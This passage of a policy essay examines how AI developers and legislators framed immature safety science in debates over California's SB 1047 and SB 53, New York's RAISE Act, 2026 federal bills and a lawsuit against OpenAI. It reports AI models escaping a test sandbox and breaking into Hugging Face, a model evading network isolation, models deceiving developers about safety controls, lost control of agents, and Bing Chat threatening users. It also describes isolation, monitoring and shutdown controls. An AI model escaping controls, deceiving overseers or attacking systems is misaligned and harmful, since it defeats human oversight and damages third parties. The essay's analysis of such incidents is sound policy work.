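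A more important change is that Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 did not mention liability. In August 2024 it had warned that transparency alone could let companies declare very weak safety practices and face nothing worse than public disapproval. It wanted stronger incentives, such as greater liability for catastrophes, private regulators or rules on insurance. SB 53's fines go some way toward this by punishing companies that break their promises, but they don't punish companies for promising too little.

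Anthropic did suggest other ways to strengthen the law. It wanted to require developers to publish more detail about their tests and safeguards, and to let regulators update the rules as the technology changed. In July 2024 it had tried to keep state agencies from setting any standards, so it had moved some way toward accepting state authority, as Amodei had said it might.

### How developers described their practices in late 2026

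By late 2026, OpenAI was using immature science in a different way. In July its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 November the company published OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, which explains how it protects against its own models from training to release. There are four kinds of protection:

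- alignment training;
- isolation, which limits the files, tools and networks a model can reach;
- blocking safeguards, which stop dangerous requests and actions;
- monitoring, so that staff can detect unusual behaviour and intervene.

日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a summary in Japanese, explains why OpenAI uses all four. The company thinks that, given current research, nobody can rely on alignment alone to prevent harm. It therefore relies on isolation and monitoring during training, when a model's alignment is most uncertain. It disconnects training from the internet, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI thus treats the limits of alignment research as a reason to adopt other safeguards, and it can show that it has adopted them.

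The document also reports a failure on 20 September, when a model in training used a flaw in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the work. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. Disclosing this was somewhat against OpenAI's interest, but less so than it would have been before the Hugging Face incident, when the company had less need to show that it could find and admit its own mistakes.

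OpenAI also asked for laws. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), the company's chief global affairs officer lists its recent safeguards and then calls for mandatory national requirements that developers monitor their models for misaligned behaviour and "demonstrate that effective safeguards are in place". This is close to the "reasonable assurance" standard that Anthropic had wanted removed from SB 1047, although Lehane doesn't say what the penalty for failing would be.

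Lehane acknowledges that frontier developers "largely set their own rules" and that no first attempt at a law will be perfect, but he considers waiting too long the greater risk. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* similarly proposes that governments establish the safeguards that already have consensus and strengthen them as they learn. In 2024 Anthropic feared that early rules would lock in poor practices. OpenAI's answer is to expect mistakes and revise the rules often, which works only if legislators do so.

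The proposals still leave developers to write much of the standard. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that structured safety documentation should be required before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model is trained by trial and error. Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument that a system's risks are acceptable, as in aviation and nuclear power. But OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of AI capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. It offers its own guidelines as "best practices" and expects them to change. A law based on this proposal would require the developer to argue that the risks are acceptable, and its strictness would depend on who judged that argument.

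OpenAI had gone further on independent assessment than in earlier years. Lehane endorsed two California bills on the subject, one creating a process to designate qualified assessors and the other setting rules for AI auditors. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The arrangement includes rules on conflicts of interest and on publishing results. If the assessors can publish unwelcome findings, outsiders will rely less on OpenAI's own account of how well its practices work.

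According to Lehane, a recent jump in capabilities led OpenAI to support some bills it had not previously endorsed. That jump was new evidence, but OpenAI also had a new incentive, since its own models had just attacked another business and supporting stricter rules was a way to repair its reputation. The jump and the attack happened in the same summer, so the timing doesn't show how much each influenced the change.

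OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers its legal duties and is separate from the Preparedness Framework, its own policy on severe risks. The company says the Preparedness Framework is meant to advance the science as well as describe its evolving practices, so its definitions may differ from those in the legal document. This separation is sensible in a field that changes quickly, but it also means the law may not stop OpenAI from dropping a practice that goes beyond what the law requires.

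Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had also changed repeatedly, reaching version 3.4 by July, less than three years after the first version. It now begins with recommendations for the whole industry and provides for outside review of the company's risk reports. The number of revisions supports Anthropic's 2024 claim that such policies were still unsettled, but doesn't by itself show whether the policy was improving.

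### What Anthropic told investors

In October 2026 Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, which required it to describe its risks to investors. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company warned the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic had told California's legislators much the same about catastrophic risk two years earlier, so it was consistent with both audiences on whether the hazard exists.

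The warning is barely a statement against interest, because under US law investors can sue a company that leaves a material risk out of such a filing, which gives companies good reason to list every serious danger they can think of. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, Anthropic also gave a more specific warning about its reputation for caring about safety, saying that its stance might bring political backlash or disproportionate regulatory action. That counts a little against the theory that the company talks about danger purely for commercial advantage, since it apparently expects some harm from doing so as well.

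The filing's emphasis is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's public image. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz found that the filing mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering matter. He thought the company was downplaying both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also took the filing to mean that Anthropic would not unilaterally slow frontier AI development, and that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to use AI to build better AI.

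Refusing to slow down unless competitors do too is consistent with Anthropic's 2024 statement that private incentives were inadequate. The difference in emphasis between the securities filing and the policy letter is better evidence of tailoring a message to an audience, because investors want to hear that safety won't cost them much. But lawyers largely dictate the form of a securities filing, and we can't determine how much of the difference is due to them by comparing the two documents.

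### The charge that safety work wards off regulation

Yew and Judge give the most developed argument that developers' safety practices serve their interests in avoiding regulation. They build on the legal scholar Tim Wu, who in 2003 described two ways a company can reduce the burden of a law. It can avoid the law by changing its conduct so that the law no longer applies or is harder to enforce, or it can change the law, mainly through lobbying. Wu concentrated on avoidance, and his main example was file-sharing software such as Napster and KaZaA, whose designers tried to get around copyright law.

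Yew and Judge argue that AI companies can use technology for both purposes. Encryption is an example of avoidance. In 2018 Google and Mastercard made a deal to combine encrypted data to learn whether people who saw an advertisement online later bought the product in a shop. Since privacy laws mostly protect information that identifies a person, a company can argue that those laws don't cover encrypted data.

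Safety evaluations are an example of changing the law. Yew and Judge describe a loop in which companies use two claims about evaluations to support each other:

1. Evaluations are rigorous enough to reveal when a model has become dangerous, so a company's voluntary promise to act on the results is a reasonable form of regulation.
2. The science of evaluation is still nascent, so it needs more research and is not ready for binding law.
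3. The research makes evaluations look more rigorous, which strengthens the case for relying on voluntary promises.

Governments and universities can take part in the loop without meaning to. Yew and Judge point out that Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI contribute to a fund for independent safety research, and that the UK's AI Security Institute often doesn't publish its findings about companies' models. They compare this to banks paying credit rating agencies to rate the banks' own bonds. The danger is that outside checks will reassure the public without ever producing a result that embarrasses a company.

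The loop describes well how the two framings could work together to keep rules voluntary, but some of the evidence for it is weak. The claims of rigour come from 2025 company policies, in which Anthropic says that evaluations can give "strong evidence" about a model's skills and OpenAI says that it invests in accurate, science-backed evaluations. The claims of immaturity come from 2023 and 2024, and evaluations could have improved by 2025. The evidence would be stronger if one company had made both claims about the same tests at the same time.

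Yew and Judge also use Amodei's August 2024 letter as an example of citing immature science to argue for light or voluntary regulation. They quote its remarks about not legislating too prescriptively and about pushing companies to invest in safety science. But in the letter, a binding law, SB 1047, would push companies to invest, and Amodei thought its benefits probably outweighed its costs. The July letter supports their argument better, because in it Anthropic cited the immaturity of the science to argue for removing the state's power to set standards.

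OpenAI's position in late 2026 only partly fits the loop, because the company still described its practices as unfinished but asked for mandatory rules. Yew and Judge could answer that mandatory rules may still suit the industry. They cite Rodrigo Ochigame, who argued that technology companies most prefer voluntary regulation, followed by rules that require technical adjustments but don't seriously reduce profits. A duty to write a safety case could be a rule of the second kind, but a duty to stop training when an independent assessor rejects the safety case would not be.

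Yew and Judge say that safety practices can have the effect of working against regulation, which could be true even if everyone involved were sincere. They do not argue that the technologies are necessarily ineffective, or that companies' descriptions of them are necessarily misleading. Encryption does protect messages, and an evaluation that helps a company resist a law may also catch a dangerous model.

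Their method, like any close reading of published documents, is poorly suited to establishing motive. It can show that the evidence for a claim was thin, as with Anthropic's "effective" framework, or that a request didn't follow from the reason given for it. But researchers, lawyers and lobbyists may each have approved the same sentence in a letter to a legislator for different reasons.

Anthropic's silence about liability in its 2025 endorsement shows how hard it is to infer a developer's motives from its public statements. The company may have decided that a bill without liability was better than another veto, or that fines for broken promises were enough for the time being. It may also have noticed that, as its models became more capable, it was increasingly likely to be the company that had to pay.

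## What legislators said: codifying promises and finding a standard that can be enforced

Legislators have a practical reason to prefer the adoption-gap framing. An enforceable law has to name conduct that a court or an agency can check. A judge can tell whether a company published a safety framework and followed it, but not whether it obeyed an order to "make AI safe". If companies have already promised the conduct, the law's sponsor can also point to those promises when critics call it impossible or ruinously expensive. These advantages exist whether or not the promised practices would prevent a catastrophe.

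### SB 1047 as a set of promises made binding

When the California Assembly passed SB 1047 by 49 votes to 15 in August 2024, Senator Scott Wiener called the bill a "light touch" measure that "codifies commitments that the largest AI companies have already voluntarily made" (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*).

The final version covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to:

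- write a safety plan, publish a redacted copy and follow it;
- protect the model from theft and be able to shut it down completely;
- test whether the model could cause a "critical harm", which roughly meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage;
- take reasonable care to prevent such harm, and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of it;
- hire an outside auditor every year;
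- report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours.

Wiener's description fits about half of this list. At the White House, companies had promised to test their models and protect the weights. In Seoul, they had promised to publish safety frameworks and hold back models whose risks they could not contain. They had not promised annual audits, a complete shutdown capability, or the legal protection that the bill gave employees who reported dangers.

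SB 1047 would also have let a court find a risk unreasonable even if the company disagreed, whereas the Seoul promises left each company to decide for itself which risks were intolerable. "Codifies" is a mild word for that change, although the bill did cover many of the same subjects as the promises. Wiener had an interest in sounding mild, since he still needed the signature of a governor who was friendly to the technology industry.

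The August amendments, some of which developers had requested, made the description more accurate. Legislators replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" against critical harm with a duty of reasonable care, the ordinary standard in negligence cases. They removed criminal penalties for lying in safety filings but kept civil ones. They also exempted anyone who spent less than $10 million modifying an existing model. The attorney general could seek a fine only once harm had occurred or was imminent. The maximum fine for a first violation was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or $10 million if that cost was $100 million.

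Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener called the companies' commitments "admirable" but said that voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public".

A month earlier, the sponsor had cited the same commitments as proof that the law would be easy to obey. The two statements are compatible, because a promise can describe what companies ought to do without ensuring that they will do it. But they are in tension. If companies would have kept their promises anyway, the law would have been easy to obey but would have changed little. To matter a great deal, it would have had to restrain companies that would otherwise have broken their promises when keeping them became expensive, and those companies would not have found it easy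 to obey. It is natural for a sponsor to stress before a vote that the law is easy to obey, and after a veto that companies' promises are unreliable.

### The case against the bill: Lofgren and Newsom

In August 2024, Zoe Lofgren wrote to Wiener to oppose SB 1047. Lofgren, a Democrat, represents part of Silicon Valley in Congress and was then her party's senior member on the House science committee. She made two arguments about the state of knowledge, and one has held up better than the other.

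One objection concerned hazard knowledge. Lofgren saw little scientific evidence that advanced models could cause mass casualties, and thought the bill neglected existing harms such as deepfakes, discrimination and misinformation. The other objection was mainly about remedy knowledge. She wrote that the science of AI safety was in its infancy, and that the bill relied on unfinished guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. A week later, Lofgren and seven other Californian Democrats in Congress asked Newsom to veto the bill if it reached him in its existing form.

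Lofgren had several interests in the outcome. Technology companies employ many of her constituents and are a large source of political donations in the region. Her committee also oversees NIST, so leaving standards to NIST would have let the committee keep a say in the subject. Because of this role, she probably knew better than most state legislators how far NIST had got with the standards.

Her argument about hazards is weaker now. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out California's later law, reports that risks once thought hypothetical have become documented concerns. It cites models that exploited unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without permission. These cases are good evidence about cyberattacks but not about biological weapons, and no incident so far has come near the harm that SB 1047 defined as critical.

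Her argument about remedies still has support. In June 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* examined OpenAI's published blueprint for federal law and found that its most important requirements, including severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits, depended on methods that "do not yet exist".

Newsom's veto message was closer to Wiener's position than Lofgren's letter had been. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he wrote that companies must adopt safety protocols. But he objected that the bill selected models by their size and cost. A small, specialised model might be just as dangerous and escape the law, which would give the public a false sense of security. A large model would face strict rules even when people used it for something trivial. He wanted regulation based on empirical analysis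 of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

This argument is largely about hazard knowledge, because it concerns which systems are dangerous and in what circumstances. Wiener mocked the message as saying that the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far", but a badly aimed rule can do both, in this case by missing dangerous small models and burdening harmless uses of large ones. He also called it absurd to imply that the bill lacked an empirical basis, arguing that leading AI experts had helped write it. Expert support is some evidence for a bill, but it isn't the kind of data Newsom was asking for.

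Governor Newsom had reasons besides the evidence to be cautious. He noted in his veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. The state depends heavily on income tax from its richest residents, many of whom work in technology, and commentators already saw Newsom as a likely presidential candidate. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, said the veto showed the "enduring power and influence" of a rich industry. She may be right, but losing groups are the most likely to allege capture, as Yackee found in drug regulation.

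Newsom's later actions are more informative. He appointed a working group to study the evidence, and a year after the veto he signed a law based on its advice. He would not have needed to do either if he had cited the knowledge gap only to kill the bill. But the law he signed, SB 53, also selects models by computing power, with the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and puts its main duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. If selecting by size gave the public a false sense of security in 2024, it presumably still did in 2025. The threshold may have troubled him less when the duties attached to it cost companies less, which suggests that cost was a bigger part of his objection than his veto message implied.

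### SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

Wiener's team again described SB 53 as codifying voluntary commitments, and this time the description was nearly exact. Large developers must publish a framework, follow it, and explain any material change to it. They can be fined up to $1 million for a violation, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and a much smaller share for the largest developers. Wiener's office also said that the law creates no new liability for harm caused by AI systems. SB 53 omits the duty of reasonable care, the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models and the annual audits that were in SB 1047.

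SB 53 does go beyond company promises in its reporting rules. A developer must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services if, during a routine test, a model gives it false information about how well its safety controls are working and this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. Wiener's team called this requirement a world first. The rule is useful where the science is immature, because the developer has to report the problem even if nobody knows how to fix it.

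Singer, Ziosi and colleagues treat producing this evidence as the law's main purpose. The state lets companies design their own safety practices, makes them disclose the results, and gives public bodies some power to check. Legislators can then use what they learn to write better rules. On this view, SB 53 hasn't failed if it changes little at first, as long as officials receive useful information and act on it.

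Some people behind this approach later joined AI companies, which could raise suspicion about their advice. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar was one of three leaders of Newsom's working group and contributed to the Carnegie report, which notes that he has since moved to Anthropic. Dean Ball, one of the report's advisers, is now at OpenAI. Both moved after doing this work, which fits the companies hiring them for their expertise better than it fits them having given insincere advice. Others involved went to the state's emergency office, which receives the incident reports, and to Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, so AI companies are not the only employers that want this expertise.

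New York's RAISE Act was stronger when the state legislature passed it in June 2025. That version would have forbidden large developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Alex Bores, its sponsor in the state Assembly, also argued that the biggest developers had already promised to do much of what it required. Before Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she and legislative leaders agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. The new version dropped the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, but it kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and created an office to oversee the law.

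Illinois has since passed a similar law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Once California had passed its version, a governor elsewhere could copy it without being accused of creating a patchwork of conflicting rules. This gave the practices companies had chosen for themselves in 2023 and 2024 a second advantage, regardless of how well they worked.

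### The drafting dilemma

The history of these bills illustrates a problem in writing any AI safety law. Legislators can require current practice, which may change little but can still stop companies from abandoning it and force laggards to catch up, or they can require more and face the objection that nobody knows what to require.

Suppose a legislator wants developers to test whether their models deceive people. If the law requires a particular test, models may learn to recognise it, and companies will have to keep running it after it has become useless. If the law requires "adequate" testing, companies and officials will argue about what is adequate, and the company will usually know more about the model than the officials do. If the law only requires a description of whatever tests the company runs, a company can comply by describing poor ones.

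Legislators have tried or proposed five ways around this.

| Approach | What officials check | Who decides what is safe enough | What happens when nobody knows which measures work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Whether the company published its plan and followed it | The company | The company goes ahead, and the public learns what it did |
| Reasonable care | Whether a careful company would have acted differently | A court, usually after harm | The company goes ahead, and victims may struggle to prove fault |
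| Outside audit | Whether an independent reviewer examined the company | The auditor, within the rules it is given | The auditor can check whether the company kept its word, but has no firm basis for calling a model safe |
| Government-set standards | Whether the company met the standard | An agency | The agency writes a weak or mistaken standard, or delays |
| Licensing | Whether the company had approval before release | An agency | The agency can refuse approval until the company has better evidence |

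Reasonable care can require more than companies currently do. The classic American example is the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932. Two tugboats without working radios missed weather warnings and lost their coal barges in a storm off New Jersey. Few tugboats carried radios, so the owner could say it had followed industry practice. Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable anyway, because a whole industry may have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

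Hand was describing an adoption gap, and his reasoning depended on the radios being available. If nobody had invented a radio that worked at sea, the owner would probably have won. A court applying the same reasoning to AI could find a company negligent for not monitoring a model with tools that its rivals used, but it would have more trouble blaming the company for lacking an alignment test that no one has devised.

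Audits and government standards need people as well as methods. Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, which argues for mandatory vetting of frontier models, says the $15 million budget is too small for systematic assessment by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests models. More research wouldn't fix that shortage of money. Calling the science immature can hide a funding problem, because a legislature that declines to fund an agency can then cite the agency's slow progress as evidence that the subject is too hard to regulate.

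Licensing differs from the other approaches mainly in who bears the burden when nobody knows whether a model is safe. A disclosure law allows a company to release such a model, while a licensing law can treat the uncertainty as a reason to refuse. The knowledge-gap framing then becomes an argument for a strict law, and companies have a strong incentive to fund better tests. But an agency with poor tests could block harmless models for years, or approve a dangerous one and officially certify it as safe.

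### The federal bills of 2026

Bills in Congress became much stricter during 2026. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft in June that would have overridden state laws for three years. Unlike the state laws, the draft counted some incidents as reportable even if nobody had been hurt, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. But it left out cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape controls, so it might have displaced the rule that Wiener's team was proudest of.

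The two introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the website LessWrong, called it "a visibility bill at heart". All developers above the familiar computing threshold would have to report on their models and on incidents. Those with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to publish a framework and undergo an annual audit. A still higher tier, of roughly five companies, would have to hire a licensed verification organisation to assess them continuously.

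One definition in the July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Congresswoman Trahan, 2026) refers to "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". How that definition worked in practice would depend largely on who decided what was acceptable.

Representative Scott Peters, who had signed the 2024 letter asking Newsom to veto SB 1047, supported the FRONTIER Act. In a release from the Office of Congressman Obernolte, he praised its "clear, uniform transparency, and safety standards". Two years of new evidence could explain the change, but so could a preference for federal law, since he also contrasted the bill with having fifty different state laws. A federal legislator can hold that preference regardless of the science, so we can't infer much about his view of the evidence from his positions on the two bills.

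By early December there were three serious proposals, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared for the newsletter Transformer. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish a system for evaluating advanced models, and allow the government to block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in how they deal with the drafting dilemma:

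- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent verification organisations.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also uses such organisations, but requires a licence before a company can release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, puts government evaluators inside companies and makes models meet government-set standards before internal or public use. It also makes developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others.

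The FRONTIER Act's procedures rely on the adoption-gap framing, since companies already know how to publish frameworks and admit assessors. The act is more cautious in defining what safety requires, and leaves most of that to companies and verifiers.

Schiff's case for regulation is mostly about adoption. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) compared AI companies to the social media companies that Congress had left to regulate themselves. He called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions, and was glad that the companies were "clamoring for regulation". But a licence goes further than monitoring, because a lack of knowledge about a model can count against releasing it.

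The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act use company promises in almost the opposite way to how Wiener used them in 2024. In the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs complains that companies "write their own rules" while their models hack other companies, and wants a law under which safety "never depends on a company's promise". Maloy, the only Republican sponsor of any of the three bills, makes the more modest claim that companies should be able to show "they've done their homework" before a powerful system goes into wide use.

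Both remarks fit the adoption-gap framing, but one part of the bill makes more sense if the necessary safeguards do not exist yet. Hashim and colleagues report that CAISI could limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require meaningful human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. If developers could already control such research reliably, officials would have less reason to slow it down. Apart from emergency powers to halt a model, most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months. The delay would give officials time to write standards, but if progress continues at its recent speed, the models they have in mind may be obsolete by then.

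It is hard to know how much political risk sponsors take with these proposals. Congress ends its term in early January 2027, and bills that have not passed by then lapse, so introducing one in December mainly signals a position for the next Congress. Regulation is also popular. Hashim and colleagues cite a poll, commissioned by Transformer, in which voters wanted the next president to support an AI slowdown. Legislators who fear an AI catastrophe and legislators who only want votes would currently act in much the same way.

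Republican leaders in the Senate had been negotiating separately. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarised a Reuters report from September that John Thune, Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were discussing a bill that would impose a duty of care on developers, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. A few days later, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups wrote to the Senate to ask that the government, not the companies, set the standards and that states remain free to go further.

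### The White House deadline for auditors

While Congress debated, the Trump administration returned to voluntary promises. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that the president and the heads of leading AI companies agreed on 29 September to an accord that included independent audits and protections against models entering systems unexpectedly. The accord contained no dates, but on 3 December the administration's AI task force met six signatories (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) and they agreed on some.

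Each company is to form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. It is to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

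Such short deadlines imply the adoption-gap framing, since nobody could expect a company to solve a research problem in eight weeks. Yet the controls are supposed to "monitor the alignment of models around critical areas", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Jerusalem Post article carrying a Reuters report. A company can hire an auditor by New Year's Eve, but because alignment is still so hard to measure, the auditor will have to check it mainly against the company's own standards.

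The administration also wants data centres built quickly, and the accord lets it respond to public alarm without slowing anyone down. The deadlines put little burden on the companies and may weaken the case for a law. The audits could still give Congress some of the evidence it lacks if the auditors publish critical findings.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has tried to enforce safety without waiting for new legislation. On 16 November 2026 he sued OpenAI over its models' attack on Hugging Face in July. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and missed signs that they had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI deliberately tests models without safeguards that it includes in its public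 products.

The suit depends on the adoption-gap framing more than any of the bills do. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and dismisses talk of rogue AI as science fiction, because a company is much easier to blame for neglecting a known precaution than for failing to solve a scientific problem. OpenAI's answer fits the opposing view, that safety is an unsolved problem. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes company spokesperson Drew Pusateri, who said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified.

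Each side's description serves its legal position, and each could be right about a different part of the incident. Why the models attacked another company may well be an open scientific question. Whether OpenAI should have kept a dangerous model away from the internet, or noticed sooner that it had got out, is an ordinary security question. Even if other labs had the same problem, that would not settle the matter, for the reason Hand gave in the tugboat case.

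Bonta relies on California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, both much older than SB 53. Under unfair competition law, a safety promise can have legal force even if no legislature has codified it, because a company that misdescribes its practices may be deceiving the public. Bonta alleges, as Xinhua reports in *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), that the company admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in tests more than 80 times, but told the public about only 27 of these incidents.

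The state wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted only the undisclosed incidents, of which there were about 53, the total would be about $265,000 (53 × 2 × $2,500), which is trivial for OpenAI. But California courts have sometimes counted each misleading message as a separate violation, which could make the total far larger. The more serious threat is probably the state's request for court orders that would change how OpenAI tests its models and make it give up any profits from the alleged violations.

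Boone reports that Bonta's complaint also cites OpenAI's own finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Bonta presents the finding as evidence that OpenAI knew the danger and went ahead, though OpenAI could present it as evidence that supervision is an unsolved problem. If Bonta wins on that basis, other developers may become more reluctant to publish what they don't know how to do. A legal duty to report incidents, like the one in SB 53, would then matter more, because companies couldn't protect themselves by keeping quiet.

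## The comparison with tobacco and fossil fuels: when a call for more evidence is a way to delay

Lofgren's letter and Newsom's veto message both asked for stronger evidence before California regulated advanced AI. Tobacco and oil companies made similar reasonable-sounding requests for decades while their own research pointed to the danger. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) draws on that history to argue that a high standard of evidence can delay useful rules, including rules that would produce better evidence. If that argument is right, people can use the knowledge-gap framing to delay the collection of the missing evidence.

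### What tobacco and oil companies knew

By the mid-1950s several large studies had linked smoking to lung cancer and early death. In 1954 John W. Hill, the head of a powerful public relations firm, persuaded the leaders of the biggest American tobacco companies to respond by funding their own research. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* (2024), the companies wanted to promote sceptics' views and create controversy among scientists.

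The companies' internal research confirmed the harm. Newsom's working group recounts this history in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written after the veto. The report quotes a tobacco executive's remark that "doubt is our product".

In January 1964 a committee advising the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking caused lung cancer in men and was serious enough to "warrant appropriate remedial action", as quoted in *Blowing Smoke*. In March 1965 Bowman Gray, chairman of the cigarette maker R. J. Reynolds, was still asking for more evidence. He told the Senate that any warning should reflect "the lack of definitive clinical and laboratory scientific evidence", according to the Cry Wolf Project. The first compulsory label, in 1966, said only that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Companies had lobbied for that single line and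 against stronger warnings, such as the skull and crossbones that a South Dakota bill would have required on cigarette packs.

The industry also argued that its own conduct made laws unnecessary. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* (2025) describes a 1989 planning document, written for a large British tobacco company, which showed that companies knew their voluntary agreements on labels and marketing didn't work. They promoted the agreements anyway, to avoid mandatory rules and gain credibility with governments. So tobacco companies could tell legislators both that the science was too unsettled for a law and that responsible companies didn't need one. Yew and Judge describe a similar loop in AI.

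Oil companies had similar private knowledge. In 1968 researchers working for the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, linked rising carbon dioxide to rising temperatures and melting ice caps. An engineer later told the institute's task force that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt". Six months after that, in 1980, the institute published a booklet that played down the risk. The California report adds that ExxonMobil's researchers modelled future warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company publicly called such projections uncertain.

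### The case against waiting for proof

Casper and colleagues' argument has four steps:

1. Industries facing regulation have repeatedly demanded more evidence in order to delay it.
2. The existing evidence about AI leaves out some harms, because companies choose what to disclose, some harms are hard to measure, and many researchers have ties to the industry.
3. Legislators who insist on strong evidence will therefore neglect those harms.
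4. Some rules would produce the missing evidence, so ignorance is a reason to pass them.

Their example of selective disclosure is Bing Chat, a web assistant that Microsoft announced in February 2023. It sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on it, so outside researchers could not learn which technical and management decisions had led to it.

Some harms are also easier to measure than others. A developer can readily check whether a model makes openly racist remarks, but subtler prejudice often remains in how the model describes different groups of people. Casper and colleagues cite Ren and colleagues, who found that many tests of whether a model is harmless mostly reflected how capable it was. A clean record can mislead people too. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986.

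In September 2024, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues wrote in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that legislators should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before adopting "highly committal policy". The article came out five days before Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and it cited the debate over that bill as an example of one without an agreed evidence base. The seventeen authors listed only university and research institute affiliations, but Casper and colleagues found that five of them also had undisclosed ties to companies. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and others had co-founded companies that AI rules might affect, such as Databricks and World Labs.

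The authors should have disclosed this, especially in an article meant to influence legislation. But it doesn't show that their companies shaped the argument, since twelve people not on that list signed the same text.

Casper and colleagues also printed three quotations side by side with the subjects blacked out, and invited readers to guess which came from the AI debate. A doctor in the tobacco debate wanted no action unless "it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence". Members of Congress opposing the AI bill SB 1047 accepted that the risks might justify a precaution but thought that "current evidence suggests otherwise". The climate sceptic Fred Singer considered the science "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time".

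The quotations are hard to tell apart with the subject blacked out, but a reader needs to know the subject to judge them. An official who refuses to approve an untested drug could say much the same and be right. None of the three speakers was a company. The exercise shows that people have used this argument for bad causes, which is a reason to check it carefully but not to reject it. Casper and colleagues themselves warn against jumping to conclusions from quotations out of context.

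### Rules that produce evidence

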